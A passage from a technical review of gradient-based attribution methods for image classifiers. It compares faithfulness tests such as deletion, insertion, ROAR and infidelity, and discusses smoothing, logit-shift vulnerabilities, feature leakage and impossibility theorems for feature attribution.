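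| Random scattered pixels | 0.138 | 0.179 | 0.041 |
| Random blob | 0.205 | 0.187 | −0.018 |

Random scattered pixels did almost as well as the raw gradient on deletion. Removing scattered pixels probably damages fine texture all over the image, so the probability falls quickly whichever pixels are removed. Deletion with a smooth map removes compact regions and doesn't get this advantage. Deletion scores can therefore make smoothing seem to reduce faithfulness even when the raw map's fine detail carries no information. Insertion separates the gradient from both kinds of random map much more clearly.

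Gong and colleagues use a deletion score to measure how much faithfulness a map loses when it is sparsified. In their opening example, a single image, setting the low attributions to zero reduced the score by more than 82%, but the losses in their larger comparison were smaller. Sparsifying the raw gradient lowered the score by 3% when they counted 20 removal steps, 19% with 50 steps and 36% with 100. Thresholding leaves most pixels tied at zero, so once the surviving pixels are gone, the order of removal is arbitrary. This probably explains why the loss grew with the number of steps. Sparse MoreauGrad showed the same pattern, with losses of 11%, 32% and 46% relative to SmoothGrad, but the loss for sparsified SmoothGrad fell from 25% to 18%. Gong and colleagues compared both of these methods with SmoothGrad, so these losses leave out any effect of the averaging itself.

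The fill value matters too, since the network's output may change merely because an image with holes is unfamiliar. ROAD, a variant that Rong, Leemann and colleagues proposed in 2022, makes the holes less conspicuous by filling each removed pixel with a slightly noisy average of its neighbours. However, this changes which maps do well, because removing an isolated pixel can have little effect if the fill nearly restores it, while the pixels around a large hole can't restore its middle. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues make a similar point about random sets of pixels and prefer to remove whole squares.

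### Networks with a known answer

None of these tests can check a map against the true attributions, so some researchers build networks for which they know at least part of the true attributions.

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele arrange four photographs in a two-by-two grid. In their DiFull test, each photograph passes through the network separately and has its own classifier at the end. The score for the top-left photograph then can't depend on the other three, so any attribution outside the top-left cell must be wrong. The test measures the share of positive attribution that falls in the correct cell, and a map spread evenly over the grid would get 0.25.

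Raw gradients and Integrated Gradients were nearly perfect, because the derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero. Grad-CAM did worse. Rao and colleagues had put another photograph of the same class in the bottom-right cell, and Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs, although only one could have influenced the score.

They also blurred the finished heatmaps of two methods, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, which is different from what SmoothGrad does. In an ordinary network, where all four photographs feed into one classifier, heavy blurring put much more of the attribution in the right cell. On VGG11, an older convolutional network, blurred Integrated Gradients scored higher than Grad-CAM. In DiFull, the same blurring slightly lowered the scores because it spread attribution across the borders between cells.

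The benefit also depended on the architecture. Rao and colleagues found that blurring gradient times input didn't help on ResNet-18, or on VGG11 with added batch normalisation, which recentres the values passing between layers. They suggest that recentring makes the signs of the contributions close to random, so adding up neighbouring scores no longer shows which parts of the image count for the class.

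DiFull would not reveal a problem with SmoothGrad, because a pixel that can't affect the output has zero gradient in every noisy copy, so its average gradient is also zero. The test also can't assess the scores within the correct cell. A map could give every pixel in that cell the same positive score and still get a perfect result.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, go further and set a network's weights by hand. They argue that training on artificial data is not enough, because a network may not use the features its designers intended. One network they trained was 100% accurate but used only the objects near the edge of the image and ignored those in the centre. Their main hand-built network counts the pixels of each of several colours and picks the most common colour, so every pixel in a coloured patch matters equally.

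In this setting, Integrated Gradients failed Zhang and colleagues' test with the usual black baseline but passed when the baseline was the actual background colour, a dark grey. Grad-CAM passed for features that count in favour of the class. However, because Grad-CAM's maps are coarse, Zhang and colleagues smoothed the correct answer before the comparison, so the result doesn't show that Grad-CAM finds the right pixels.

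They then used the known answer to check the deletion and insertion tests. For each test, they computed the correlation between its ranking of the attribution methods and the ranking by agreement with the known answer. Colours outside the design had no effect in one version of the network but produced erratic outputs in the other, as unfamiliar inputs often do in trained networks.

| Test | Correlation with the truth, unfamiliar colours ignored | Correlation with the truth, erratic response to them |
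|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |

When responses were erratic, insertion scores were almost useless for identifying which methods were right. Insertion was the better test in the random-map comparison but the worse one here, so neither test is safe to use alone. A hand-built colour counter is very different from a trained classifier, and Zhang and colleagues present their setup as a way to find methods that fail, not as proof that the others work.

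### Results in favour of smoothing

Muzellec and colleagues found that filtering out fine detail improves most gradient-based maps. Their method, FORGrad, removes all spatial frequencies above a cut-off from the gradient, then computes the attribution map as usual. For each combination of network and attribution method, they chose the cut-off with the highest insertion-minus-deletion score on 1,280 images and tested it on 1,280 others. The table shows the scores on ResNet-50 with two ways of filling in missing pixels.

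| Map | Fill of 0, unfiltered | Fill of 0, filtered | Random fill, unfiltered | Random fill, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

Filtering raised every score in the table, but the ranking of the methods changed with the fill. Filtered SmoothGrad scored well above the filtered gradient with a fill of 0 but well below it with a random fill. For the raw gradient with a random fill, the whole gain came from insertion, which rose from 0.27 to 0.37, while deletion became slightly worse.

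The test images were new, so the gains don't come from fitting the cut-off to particular photographs, but Muzellec and colleagues chose the cut-off to maximise the same score that they then reported. They had not used another measure, μFidelity, for tuning. It is the correlation between the total attribution score of random sets of pixels and the fall in the output when those pixels are replaced. Filtering made almost no difference to μFidelity, with the raw gradient going from 0.40 to 0.39. They attribute this to the measure's bias towards scattered maps, since random scattered maps got 0.31 and random blobs only 0.14. Filtering did make the raw gradient more stable when they added noise to the input.

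They argue that the fine detail is an artefact. Much of it appears where the network shrinks its internal images, especially by max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. The detail was just as strong in an untrained ResNet-50, and replacing max-pooling with averaging reduced it. This is good evidence that the detail comes from the architecture rather than from training. However, max-pooling is part of the function the network computes, so the gradient, including its fine detail, is still a correct derivative of that function.

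A single max-pooling step shows how both views can be right. Let $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 0.9). The raw gradient is (1, 0), and spreading it evenly over the two neighbours gives a smoothed map of (0.5, 0.5). If $x_1$ falls by 0.05, the output also falls by 0.05, which matches the raw gradient's prediction and is twice the smoothed map's. If $x_1$ falls by 0.5, $x_2$ becomes the maximum and the output falls by only 0.1, whereas the raw gradient predicts a fall of 0.5 and the smoothed map a fall of 0.25. If $x_2$ rises by 0.5 instead, the output rises by 0.4, whereas the raw gradient predicts no change and the smoothed map a rise of 0.25.

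Muzellec and colleagues tested something similar on whole networks by using filtered gradients to predict the output after a change to the input. The predictions were nearly as good as those from the unfiltered gradient, and better than those from shuffled, random or zero gradients. Such a result depends on the choice of input changes. If a change varies gradually across the image, the effects of the gradient's fine detail almost cancel out when summed, so removing that detail hardly alters the prediction.

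### When SmoothGrad is the most faithful map

The theoretical case for smoothing comes from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. They proposed the infidelity measure introduced earlier, which scores a map's predictions under random input changes $I$. Finding the map $\phi$ with the lowest infidelity is then a least-squares regression of output changes on input changes, and the solution satisfies

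$$\mathbb{E}\big[I I^\top\big]\,\phi^* = \mathbb{E}\big[I\,\big(f(x) - f(x - I)\big)\big]$$

Yeh and colleagues show that this solution is a weighted average of Integrated Gradients maps, each using a changed input $x - I$ as the baseline. It becomes simpler when the changes are Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every feature. The matrix on the left is then $\sigma^2$ times the identity. By Stein's lemma, a standard result about Gaussian variables, the right-hand side equals $\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x - I)]$. Dividing both sides by $\sigma^2$ gives

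$$\phi^* = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x - I)\big]$$

which is SmoothGrad. For Gaussian changes of a given size, no other list of feature scores has a lower infidelity than SmoothGrad with the same amount of noise. As the changes shrink towards zero, the best map approaches the raw gradient, and Yeh and colleagues prove the corresponding result for changes to one feature at a time.

The rippled line of the previous section, where the raw gradient was 6 and the smoothed one 1, shows how large the difference can be. The infidelities at $x = 0$ are:

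| Standard deviation of the input changes | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.255 | 0.005 |

The raw gradient's infidelity is about 36 times lower than SmoothGrad's for the small changes, but SmoothGrad's is about 50 times lower for the large ones. Ye and Farnia's fidelity error corresponds to changes of vanishing size, so SmoothGrad's departure from 6 counts only as a loss of fidelity. Both analyses are correct, and they differ on how smoothing affects faithfulness because they assume different changes to the input.

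The most faithful map for a set of changes may still be a poor one. In the bottom row of the table, SmoothGrad leaves about a third of the variation in the output unexplained, because a straight line can't fit the ripple.

Yeh and colleagues also show that, under certain conditions, averaging a method's maps over nearby inputs makes them more stable from one input to the next and improves their fidelity. They report that it did both in most of their experiments. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) cites this result alongside other work in which averaging drastically reduced faithfulness. The two findings are compatible because averaging helps only when the neighbourhood averaged over suits the changes one wants to predict.

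The kind of change matters as well as its size. In Zhang and colleagues' hand-built network, the detector for a colour responds most strongly to exactly that colour and stops responding one step to either side. Changing a relevant pixel to the background colour lowers the colour's count by 1. But the response falls equally in both directions, so when SmoothGrad averages the slopes around the peak, they cancel and the pixel gets a score of zero. The raw gradient doesn't give a meaningful score either, because the slope at a sharp peak is undefined. Integrated Gradients, starting from the background colour, gives the pixel a total score of 1 because it follows the change between the two colours.

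Yeh and colleagues show that several well-known methods are each the best for some kind of change to the input. If the only change is a move to one fixed baseline, the best maps are those that satisfy completeness. If the changes set one feature at a time to zero, the best map comes from occlusion, which removes each feature and records the effect. A method's low infidelity is therefore unsurprising when the test uses the changes for which the method is optimal. Low infidelity is stronger evidence when researchers choose the changes for an independent reason, such as knowing which parts of an X-ray might differ between hospitals.

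Attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite an analysis by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Once someone has specified the changes that matter, one can make them and see which of two conflicting maps better predicts the output. Sarpong and Commey's view that it is usually ill-posed to ask which explanation is correct therefore seems too pessimistic in such cases.

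### Why scores from two models are hard to compare

Someone choosing between smoothing and retraining needs to compare a smoothed map of the original network with the raw gradient of a retrained one. Gradient fidelity is unsuitable for this comparison because a raw gradient always gets a perfect score.

Deletion scores depend on how confident each network is. Suppose one network gives its predicted class a probability of 0.99 and another gives 0.60, and removing the ten most important pixels brings both down to 0.10. The probability drops by 0.89 in the first network and 0.50 in the second, even though both maps picked the right pixels. Gong and colleagues say it may be unfair to compare such scores between networks, and they report only the percentage of the score lost when the same network's map is post-processed. That percentage doesn't show whether the original network with a smoothed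 map is better or worse than the retrained network with a raw one.

Infidelity has a similar problem. Dividing all of a network's logits by 2 leaves its classifications unchanged and halves its gradient, but reduces its infidelity to a quarter. Stability scores based on distances also depend on the scale of the gradient. Muzellec and colleagues reported stability scores for the raw gradient, where lower is better, of 0.67 for ResNet-50 and 0.00007 for ConvNeXt, another image network. A difference in scale is a more likely explanation for this gap than ConvNeXt's maps being almost 10,000 times more stable.

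Networks also differ in how they respond to missing pixels. Every method that Muzellec and colleagues tested on both ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt had a lower insertion-minus-deletion score on ConvNeXt. The score for RISE fell from 0.41 to 0.13, and the score for the raw gradient fell from 0.18 to −0.01. This suggests that the scores reflect the network as well as the maps. The problem could be worse for a retrained network. If its training included noisy or altered images, its output may fall more slowly as pixels are deleted, even if the map ranks them perfectly.

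Researchers can easily reduce some of these effects by using only images that both networks classify correctly and by reporting a random map's score on each network for comparison. Dividing the infidelity by the average squared change in the output removes the effect of scale. For the rippled line and the larger changes, this gives 17 for the raw gradient and 0.33 for SmoothGrad, while a map of all zeros would get 1. But a network whose output is closer to linear will still tend to score better, because any list of feature scores predicts a nearly linear function more easily. The comparison therefore reflects both the quality of the map and the simplicity of the network.

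## Whether the unprocessed gradient describes the model

Staying close to the raw gradient is worthwhile only if the raw gradient describes the model well. Readers of attribution maps usually want to know which parts of the input led to the prediction, and the gradient can fail to show this. Training the model differently removes only some of the causes of this failure.

### A logit's gradient can change when no prediction does

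Suppose a classifier has two input features, $a$ and $b$, and two classes with logits $(2a, 0)$. The gradient of the first logit is (2, 0), and $b$ plays no part. Now add $10b$ to both logits. The gradient of the first logit becomes (2, 10), so $b$ looks five times as important as $a$. But the probabilities are the same as before, because the extra factor cancels in the softmax:

$$P_1 = \frac{e^{2a+10b}}{e^{2a+10b} + e^{10b}} = \frac{e^{2a}}{e^{2a} + 1}$$

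Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that adding any function $g(x)$ to every logit changes each logit's gradient by $\nabla g(x)$ but changes no prediction. They conclude that the gradient of a single logit is meaningless on its own. Software often makes this kind of change when it subtracts the largest logit from every logit to avoid overflow in the softmax. If we treat the shifted values as the model's logits, the predicted class always has a logit of 0, so its gradient map is blank for every image.

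The map (2, 10) is correct about the first logit. Raising $b$ by 0.1 raises that logit by 1, but it raises the second by the same amount. Smoothing doesn't help, since SmoothGrad also returns (2, 10). Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives $(2a, 10b)$. A faithfulness test that tracks the logit can't detect the problem, because (2, 10) predicts the logit perfectly. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend that deletion tests track probabilities or accuracy.

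Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, altered a real network in this way. In VGG19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, they summed the activations in the top-left cell of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. The network's probabilities didn't change. But in their examples, Grad-CAM maps computed from the logits highlighted the top-left corner, whether the class was a football, a maze or a dog. Maps computed from the probabilities didn't change. More training would not repair the altered network, because the loss does not depend on the added term.

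One can avoid the problem by differentiating something that the added function does not affect. In the two-class example, the gradients are:

| Quantity differentiated | Original logits, $a = 1$ | $10b$ added, $a = 1$ | $10b$ added, $a = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First logit | (2, 0) | (2, 10) | (2, 10) |
| Probability of class 1 | (0.21, 0) | (0.21, 0) | (0.00009, 0) |
| Loss for class 1, $-\log P_1$ | (−0.24, 0) | (−0.24, 0) | (−0.00009, 0) |
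| First logit minus second | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

The gradients of the probability and the loss almost vanish when the network is confident, and Srinivas and Fleuret warn that random effects of training can then dominate them. The gradient of the difference between two logits doesn't shrink in this way, but using it requires choosing a class to compare with. Simonyan and colleagues avoided the probability when generating images of a class because it also depends on the other classes' scores. When explaining a classification, though, those scores matter because they helped determine the result.

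Adversarial training does not rule out the added function, because its loss is computed from the probabilities and so is the same for the original and altered models on every attacked image. A penalty on the size of the logit's gradient would discourage a useless $10b$. In principle, though, a network could satisfy a penalty on the gradient of the correct class's logit just by subtracting the largest logit from all of them, at least on the images it classifies correctly.

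Some such changes also affect the gradient of the loss. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding $\epsilon\sin(mx)$ to the loss changes it by at most $\epsilon$ but can change its slope by $m\epsilon$, like the rippled line of the earlier sections. Limiting curvature during training would exclude a ripple of height 0.1 and frequency 50, whose second derivative reaches 250, but not the $10b$ term, which has no curvature.

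### Why logit gradients look meaningful anyway

Training constrains the logits' gradients so little that it is surprising they usually have recognisable structure. To explain this, Srinivas and Fleuret read $e^{f_c(x)}$, the exponential of the logit for class $c$, as an unnormalised probability density over images of that class. The logit's gradient then points towards images that are more typical of the class under this density. Adding $g(x)$ to every logit changes the density but not the classifications. They hypothesise that gradients look meaningful when the implied density resembles the real distribution of images.

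They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using score matching. This technique trains a model so that the slope of its log-density matches the slope for the real data. Nobody knows the real slope, but an identity due to Hyvärinen makes it enough to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{tr}\big(\nabla^2 f_c(x)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\nabla f_c(x)\rVert^2\Big]$$

over real images. The first term is the sum of the second derivatives, which is low when the logit has a peak at the image, and the second is low when the logit is flat there. They trained one ResNet-18 with this objective added, one with an objective that pushed the second derivatives the opposite way, and one with only a penalty on the gradient's size.

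To judge the implied densities, they altered random inputs to raise a class's logit, then checked whether a separately trained network recognised the class.

| Training | Accuracy on test images | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Reverse of score matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Penalty on gradient size | 76.6% | 80.1% |

The reverse-trained network had the noisiest gradient maps, and the score-matched and penalised networks had the cleanest. Yet the reverse-trained network was more accurate than the score-matched one, so cleaner maps did not necessarily mean a better classifier. The simple penalty also did better than score matching on the generated images, which surprised Srinivas and Fleuret. The experiment therefore supports a link between flatter logits and recognisable gradients more clearly than it supports the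 explanation based on densities.

Srinivas and Fleuret then deleted the pixels that each map ranked lowest and measured how much accuracy remained. When each network was tested with its own maps, the score-matched and penalised networks did best, but they may just tolerate altered images better. So Srinivas and Fleuret used all four networks' maps to delete pixels from images shown to the ordinary network. The maps from the score-matched and penalised networks still did better than the ordinary network's own gradient.

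For these large deletions, the gradients of other models predicted the ordinary network's behaviour better than its own gradient did. This is direct evidence that a map closer to a model's gradient is not necessarily more faithful to the model. The other models' gradients probably did better because they were cleaner maps that located the object, and most classifiers can do without the background. If the ordinary network had relied on a shortcut in the background that the other models ignored, their maps would have missed it.

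### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, addressed the unfamiliarity of images with deleted pixels in a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

1. Train a network and compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked pixels, for example the top 30%, with the average colour.
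3. Train new networks of the same design from scratch on the altered training images. Hooker and colleagues trained five for each setting.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. A lower accuracy counts in the map's favour, because it means that the removed pixels were informative.

Retraining on altered images greatly improves accuracy on them. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50 trained on normal images was right 0.5% of the time. Networks retrained on the altered images reached 63.5%, compared with 76.7% on intact ones.

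On all three datasets, removing the pixels ranked highest by the raw gradient, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation lowered accuracy less than removing random pixels. SmoothGrad also did worse than random removal, and applying it to the raw gradient or Integrated Gradients made their rankings worse. Two variants did far better than random removal. These were SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradients from the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of those gradients.

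The raw gradient failed partly because of its signs. Squaring a single gradient map, without averaging, made it perform slightly better than random. Squaring can change a ranking only if some scores are negative, so the original ranking must have put pixels with strongly negative derivatives last, however much they mattered.

ROAR also has a more basic limitation, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. The retrained network is not the one that produced the map, and it can learn from pixels that the original ignored. If two pixels carry the same information, removing one has no effect on the retrained network's accuracy, even if the original network used only that one. ROAR therefore measures where the images contain information about the label, which may not be the information the original network used.

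*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows that blurring finished attribution maps usually improves their scores, even though blurring can't add information about the network. It improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the score on ROAD, the variant with less conspicuous filling, in 78 of 81. The shape of the removed region explains much of this, because shape affects accuracy even when the region is chosen without any information about the network. On photographs of birds, networks retrained with a random 30% of pixels removed were 73% accurate, but those retrained with one random rectangle of the same area removed were only 44% accurate.

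The same bias may partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did well, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects. It is a less convincing explanation for why the raw gradient did worse than randomly chosen pixels, because those are scattered too.

### Comparing the top of the ranking with the bottom

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the assumption behind most gradient maps, which is that features with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. Their measure, DiffROAR, ranks the pixels by the size of their gradient and builds two datasets. One keeps only the top-ranked $k$% of each image's pixels and sets the rest to zero, and the other keeps only the bottom-ranked $k$%. New networks of the same design are then trained on each dataset, and

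$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy with the top } k\% - \text{accuracy with the bottom } k\%$$

A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means the pixels with the smallest gradients were more informative than those with the largest.

For ordinary ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the score was negative whenever $k$ was below 40%. Small fully connected networks scored above zero on photographs of house numbers, but about the same as a random ranking on pictures of clothing. Adversarially trained networks scored above zero much more consistently, and larger attack budgets during training gave higher scores. On the house numbers with $k$ = 10%, they scored roughly 10 to 30 percentage points higher than ordinary networks.

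The results also held for gradients of the loss, so functions added to all the logits can't explain them. But DiffROAR shares some of ROAR's weaknesses. It depends on retrained networks, and the pattern of kept pixels can itself reveal the class. According to Song and colleagues, Rong and colleagues, who proposed ROAD, had identified this problem in removal tests. If a robust network's top-ranked pixels trace the outline of a horse, a retrained network could recognise the horse from the outline alone. Scattered and clustered pixels may also differ in how informative they are, whichever network chose them.

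### BlockMNIST and feature leakage

Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew where the information about the class was. Each image consists of two square blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, called the null block, contains a fixed pattern of lines that gives no information about the class. The digit is on top in half of the images and at the bottom in the others.

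Both ordinary and adversarially trained networks classified 99.99% of test images correctly. Blanking out the null block left almost every prediction unchanged, so the networks based their decisions on the digit. Yet the gradient maps of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the maps were marking places where the digit appears in other images, an effect they call feature leakage. To check, they made a version of the dataset in which the digit is always on top. When ordinary networks were trained on that version, their gradient maps highlighted the digit and not the null block.

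They also proved that leakage can happen in a simplified setting. Each input consists of several blocks, and the signal appears in one block chosen at random from the first half. They considered networks with one hidden layer, in the limit of infinitely many units, and classifiers that separate the classes by the widest margin, which training reaches if it converges. If the noise is small enough, at least one such classifier has a gradient that is the same size in every block where the signal could appear and zero in the other blocks. Its gradient therefore shows which blocks matter for the task as a whole, but not which one contains the signal in a given input.

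In the simplest case, each input is ten numbers. One of the first five is 1 or −1, matching the class, and the rest are 0. The linear model $f = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$ classifies every input correctly, and its gradient is 1 for each of the five features at every input, because a linear model's gradient can't vary with the input. Shah and colleagues trained ordinary networks with 10,000 hidden units on this data, and the networks' gradients were also equal on all five features, although theirs could have varied. When the same kind of network was trained against attacks that could change each number by up to 0.35, it had large gradients only on the feature that was 1 or −1 in that input.

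One can write down a model that behaves this way. Let

$$s(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(z - 0.35) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z - 0.35),$$

which is zero for any $z$ between −0.35 and 0.35, and replace each $x_i$ in the sum with $s(x_i)$. If the first feature is 1 and the others are 0, this model's gradient is 1 for the first feature and 0 for the rest. An attack that changes every number by 0.35 can push the linear model's output from 1 to −0.75, which changes the predicted class, but it only lowers the new model's output from 0.65 to 0.30. Adversarial training therefore has a reason to prefer the new model, for which leakage disappears because the model itself ignores small values. The next section examines how general this effect is.

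The leaky gradient is still a correct derivative. In the linear model, raising $x_2$ from 0 to 0.1 raises the output by 0.1, as the gradient predicts. But the gradient doesn't show that $x_2$ contributed nothing to the present output. Multiplying the gradient by the input does show this, since it gives 1 for the first feature and 0 for the others. BlockMNIST is probably similar. An ordinary network has to detect a digit in either block, so the gradient in the null block may show how the output would respond if part of a digit appeared there.

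### Whether the noise is real

Feature leakage is also relevant to the dispute over whether scattered pixels in a gradient map are central to the network's decision. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* by giving a network pixels it had no reason to use. They replaced the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10-by-10-pixel patch of random noise and trained a convolutional network on these images. Its accuracy hardly changed.

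The patch had nothing to do with the class, but the network's gradient there was not zero. It was nonzero even in the inner 8 by 8 pixels, where the first layer's 3-pixel-wide filters cover only the patch. In a comparison using images that all had the same patch, most methods gave the patch a substantial score. The exceptions were DeepLIFT and RectGrad, Kim and colleagues' own method, which discards weak signals at each layer during backpropagation.

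Kim and colleagues conclude that gradient maps can be untruthful, though they note that this does not make all of the noise irrelevant. Their experiment shows that a pixel can have a non-zero gradient without helping the network with its task. It is less clear whether the map is untruthful about the network itself. When the patch is the same in every image, training does not teach the network to ignore changes in it. A convolutional network also applies the same filters everywhere, so filters that detect edges on an aeroplane will respond to edges in the patch. Changing the patch might therefore change the output, in which case the gradient there would be correct.

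A better test of the map would be to change the patch and compare the change in output with what the gradient predicts. The BlockMNIST experiment comes closer, because Shah and colleagues blanked out the null block and found that the predictions stayed the same. But the logit could have changed slightly without changing the prediction.

Kim and colleagues argue that the noise arises because ordinary networks pass irrelevant features forward instead of filtering them out. On 100 correctly classified images, they switched off internal activations in the background or on the object. Switching off the object's activations reduced the winning class's lead much more, yet the network's filters seemed to let both kinds through about equally. If they are right, training a network to filter its inputs would address the cause, whereas RectGrad filters only the map.

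### What complete and linear methods cannot reveal

Integrated Gradients avoids some of these problems by tracking how the output changes from a baseline to the input, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this creates a different problem. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

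An example with one feature shows the difficulty. Suppose the input is $x = 1$ and the baseline is 0. Model A is $f(x) = x$. Model B rises in a straight line from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1.1 at $x = 0.9$, then falls with a slope of −1, reaching 1 at $x = 1$. Completeness requires a score of 1 for both models, even though raising $x$ slightly raises the output of A and lowers that of B. The raw gradient does reflect this difference, since it is 1 for A and −1 for B.

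The theorem generalises this example under two conditions. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of changes one is asking about. The class of possible models must also contain functions that behave near the input in any of the ways one wants to distinguish and continue as piecewise linear functions elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition. Under these conditions, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any such behaviour near the input and any score, some model in the class has both.

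According to the theorem, using a feature's score to decide whether raising the feature raises or lowers the output is not guaranteed to beat random guessing. A person who ignores the score and says "lowers" 70% of the time is right about 70% of the models where the output falls and 30% of those where it rises. These rates add up to 100%, as they do for every strategy that ignores the score. The theorem states that no strategy that uses the score can *guarantee* a total above 100%, where a guarantee has to hold for every model in the class.

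Networks trained on real data might behave better than the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and tested whether the scores predicted either the direction of the effect or unusual sensitivity to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of the experiments. The raw gradient and SmoothGrad did much better on some of the five tabular datasets. On the three image datasets, where each feature was one pixel, no method did much better than chance, including the raw gradient, which the theorem does not cover.

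One response to the theorem is to give up completeness, which *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues is too restrictive. The paper instead builds attributions for complicated models by adding up those for very simple ones. This removes one premise of the theorem, but a method still needs evidence that its scores predict something.

### Whether training can weaken the theorem

Limiting how steep the model can be is not enough. Model B's slope never exceeds about 1.22 in either direction, so a limit of 1.3 would allow both models. Bilodeau and colleagues note that their proof still works when the class contains only functions with limited slopes.

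Limiting curvature does help, at least in principle. Suppose that between any two inputs, the gradient changes by at most $H$ times the distance between them. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, and this average can then differ from the gradient at $x$ by at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}H\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

In the one-feature example, the distance is 1, so if $H$ is below 2, a score of 1 guarantees that the output rises with $x$. Model B has a sharp corner at 0.9, so no such limit holds for it.

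For images, the limit would have to be extremely strict. A uniform mid-grey colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is about 194 units from a black one. To keep the average within 10% of the raw gradient's length, the gradient could change by only about 0.1% of its length per unit of distance, all the way to the black image. Adversarial training restricts the model only near the training images, typically within a few units, so it doesn't impose this limit on the rest of the path.

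Lower curvature is more useful for the raw gradient. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient can be used to tell whether the output is sensitive to a feature if the changes are small enough, and how small they must be depends on the model. Over a step of length $d$, the gradient's prediction is off by at most $Hd^2/2$. For the rippled line, where $H$ is 250, this bound is 0.0125 at a step of 0.01. If $H$ were 1, the bound would be the same at a step of about 0.16. Training for smoothness can therefore widen the range over which the gradient is reliable, but that range may still be much smaller than the changes people care about.

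### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues advise people to define the question first and then answer it by running the model. To find out whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis, for example, one can change the watermark's pixels and see what happens to the output. They analyse a simple version of this procedure, which tries $n$ random values of one feature within a distance $\delta$ and reports an effect if the output changes by more than $\epsilon$ for any of them. It never reports an effect that is not there. If the model's slope is at most $L$, it detects a real effect with a probability of at least

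$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\epsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

If the fraction is 0.1, for instance, 22 runs of the model are enough for a 90% chance. Training that halves the maximum slope $L$ doubles the fraction, so 11 runs are enough. Limiting the slope therefore reduces the number of runs needed for direct testing, though it does not fix the complete and linear methods.

The number of model runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features changed together. In Bilodeau and colleagues' example, checking whether 5% changes to ten pixels can move the output by more than 1% takes about 20,000 runs. A photograph has far too many pixels to search all their combinations this way. An attribution map may still help suggest which regions to test, even if it can't establish whether changing them moves the output.

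### Correlated features

Another theorem concerns what happens when someone retrains the model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider rankings of features by their overall importance to a model, as opposed to a map for one input. They prove that when features are correlated, no ranking can have all of these properties:

- Faithful: if one feature has a higher score than another in a model, it ranks higher for that model.
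- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
- Complete: the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties. This is unrelated to the completeness of Integrated Gradients.

The proof is short, and Caraker and colleagues checked it by computer. Suppose two thermometers always show the same temperature, $x_1 = x_2$. One training run produces the model $f = x_1$ and another produces $f = x_2$. The models make identical predictions, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A complete ranking has to put one thermometer first, and a stable ranking has to put the same one first for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them. The theorem applies whenever training can produce two models that order the features in opposite ways.

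This often happens in practice. In Caraker and colleagues' survey of 77 public datasets, rankings were unstable on 68% of them. They propose averaging the scores of many retrained models, which gives interchangeable features tied scores. The average is stable, but it no longer describes which feature any particular model uses.

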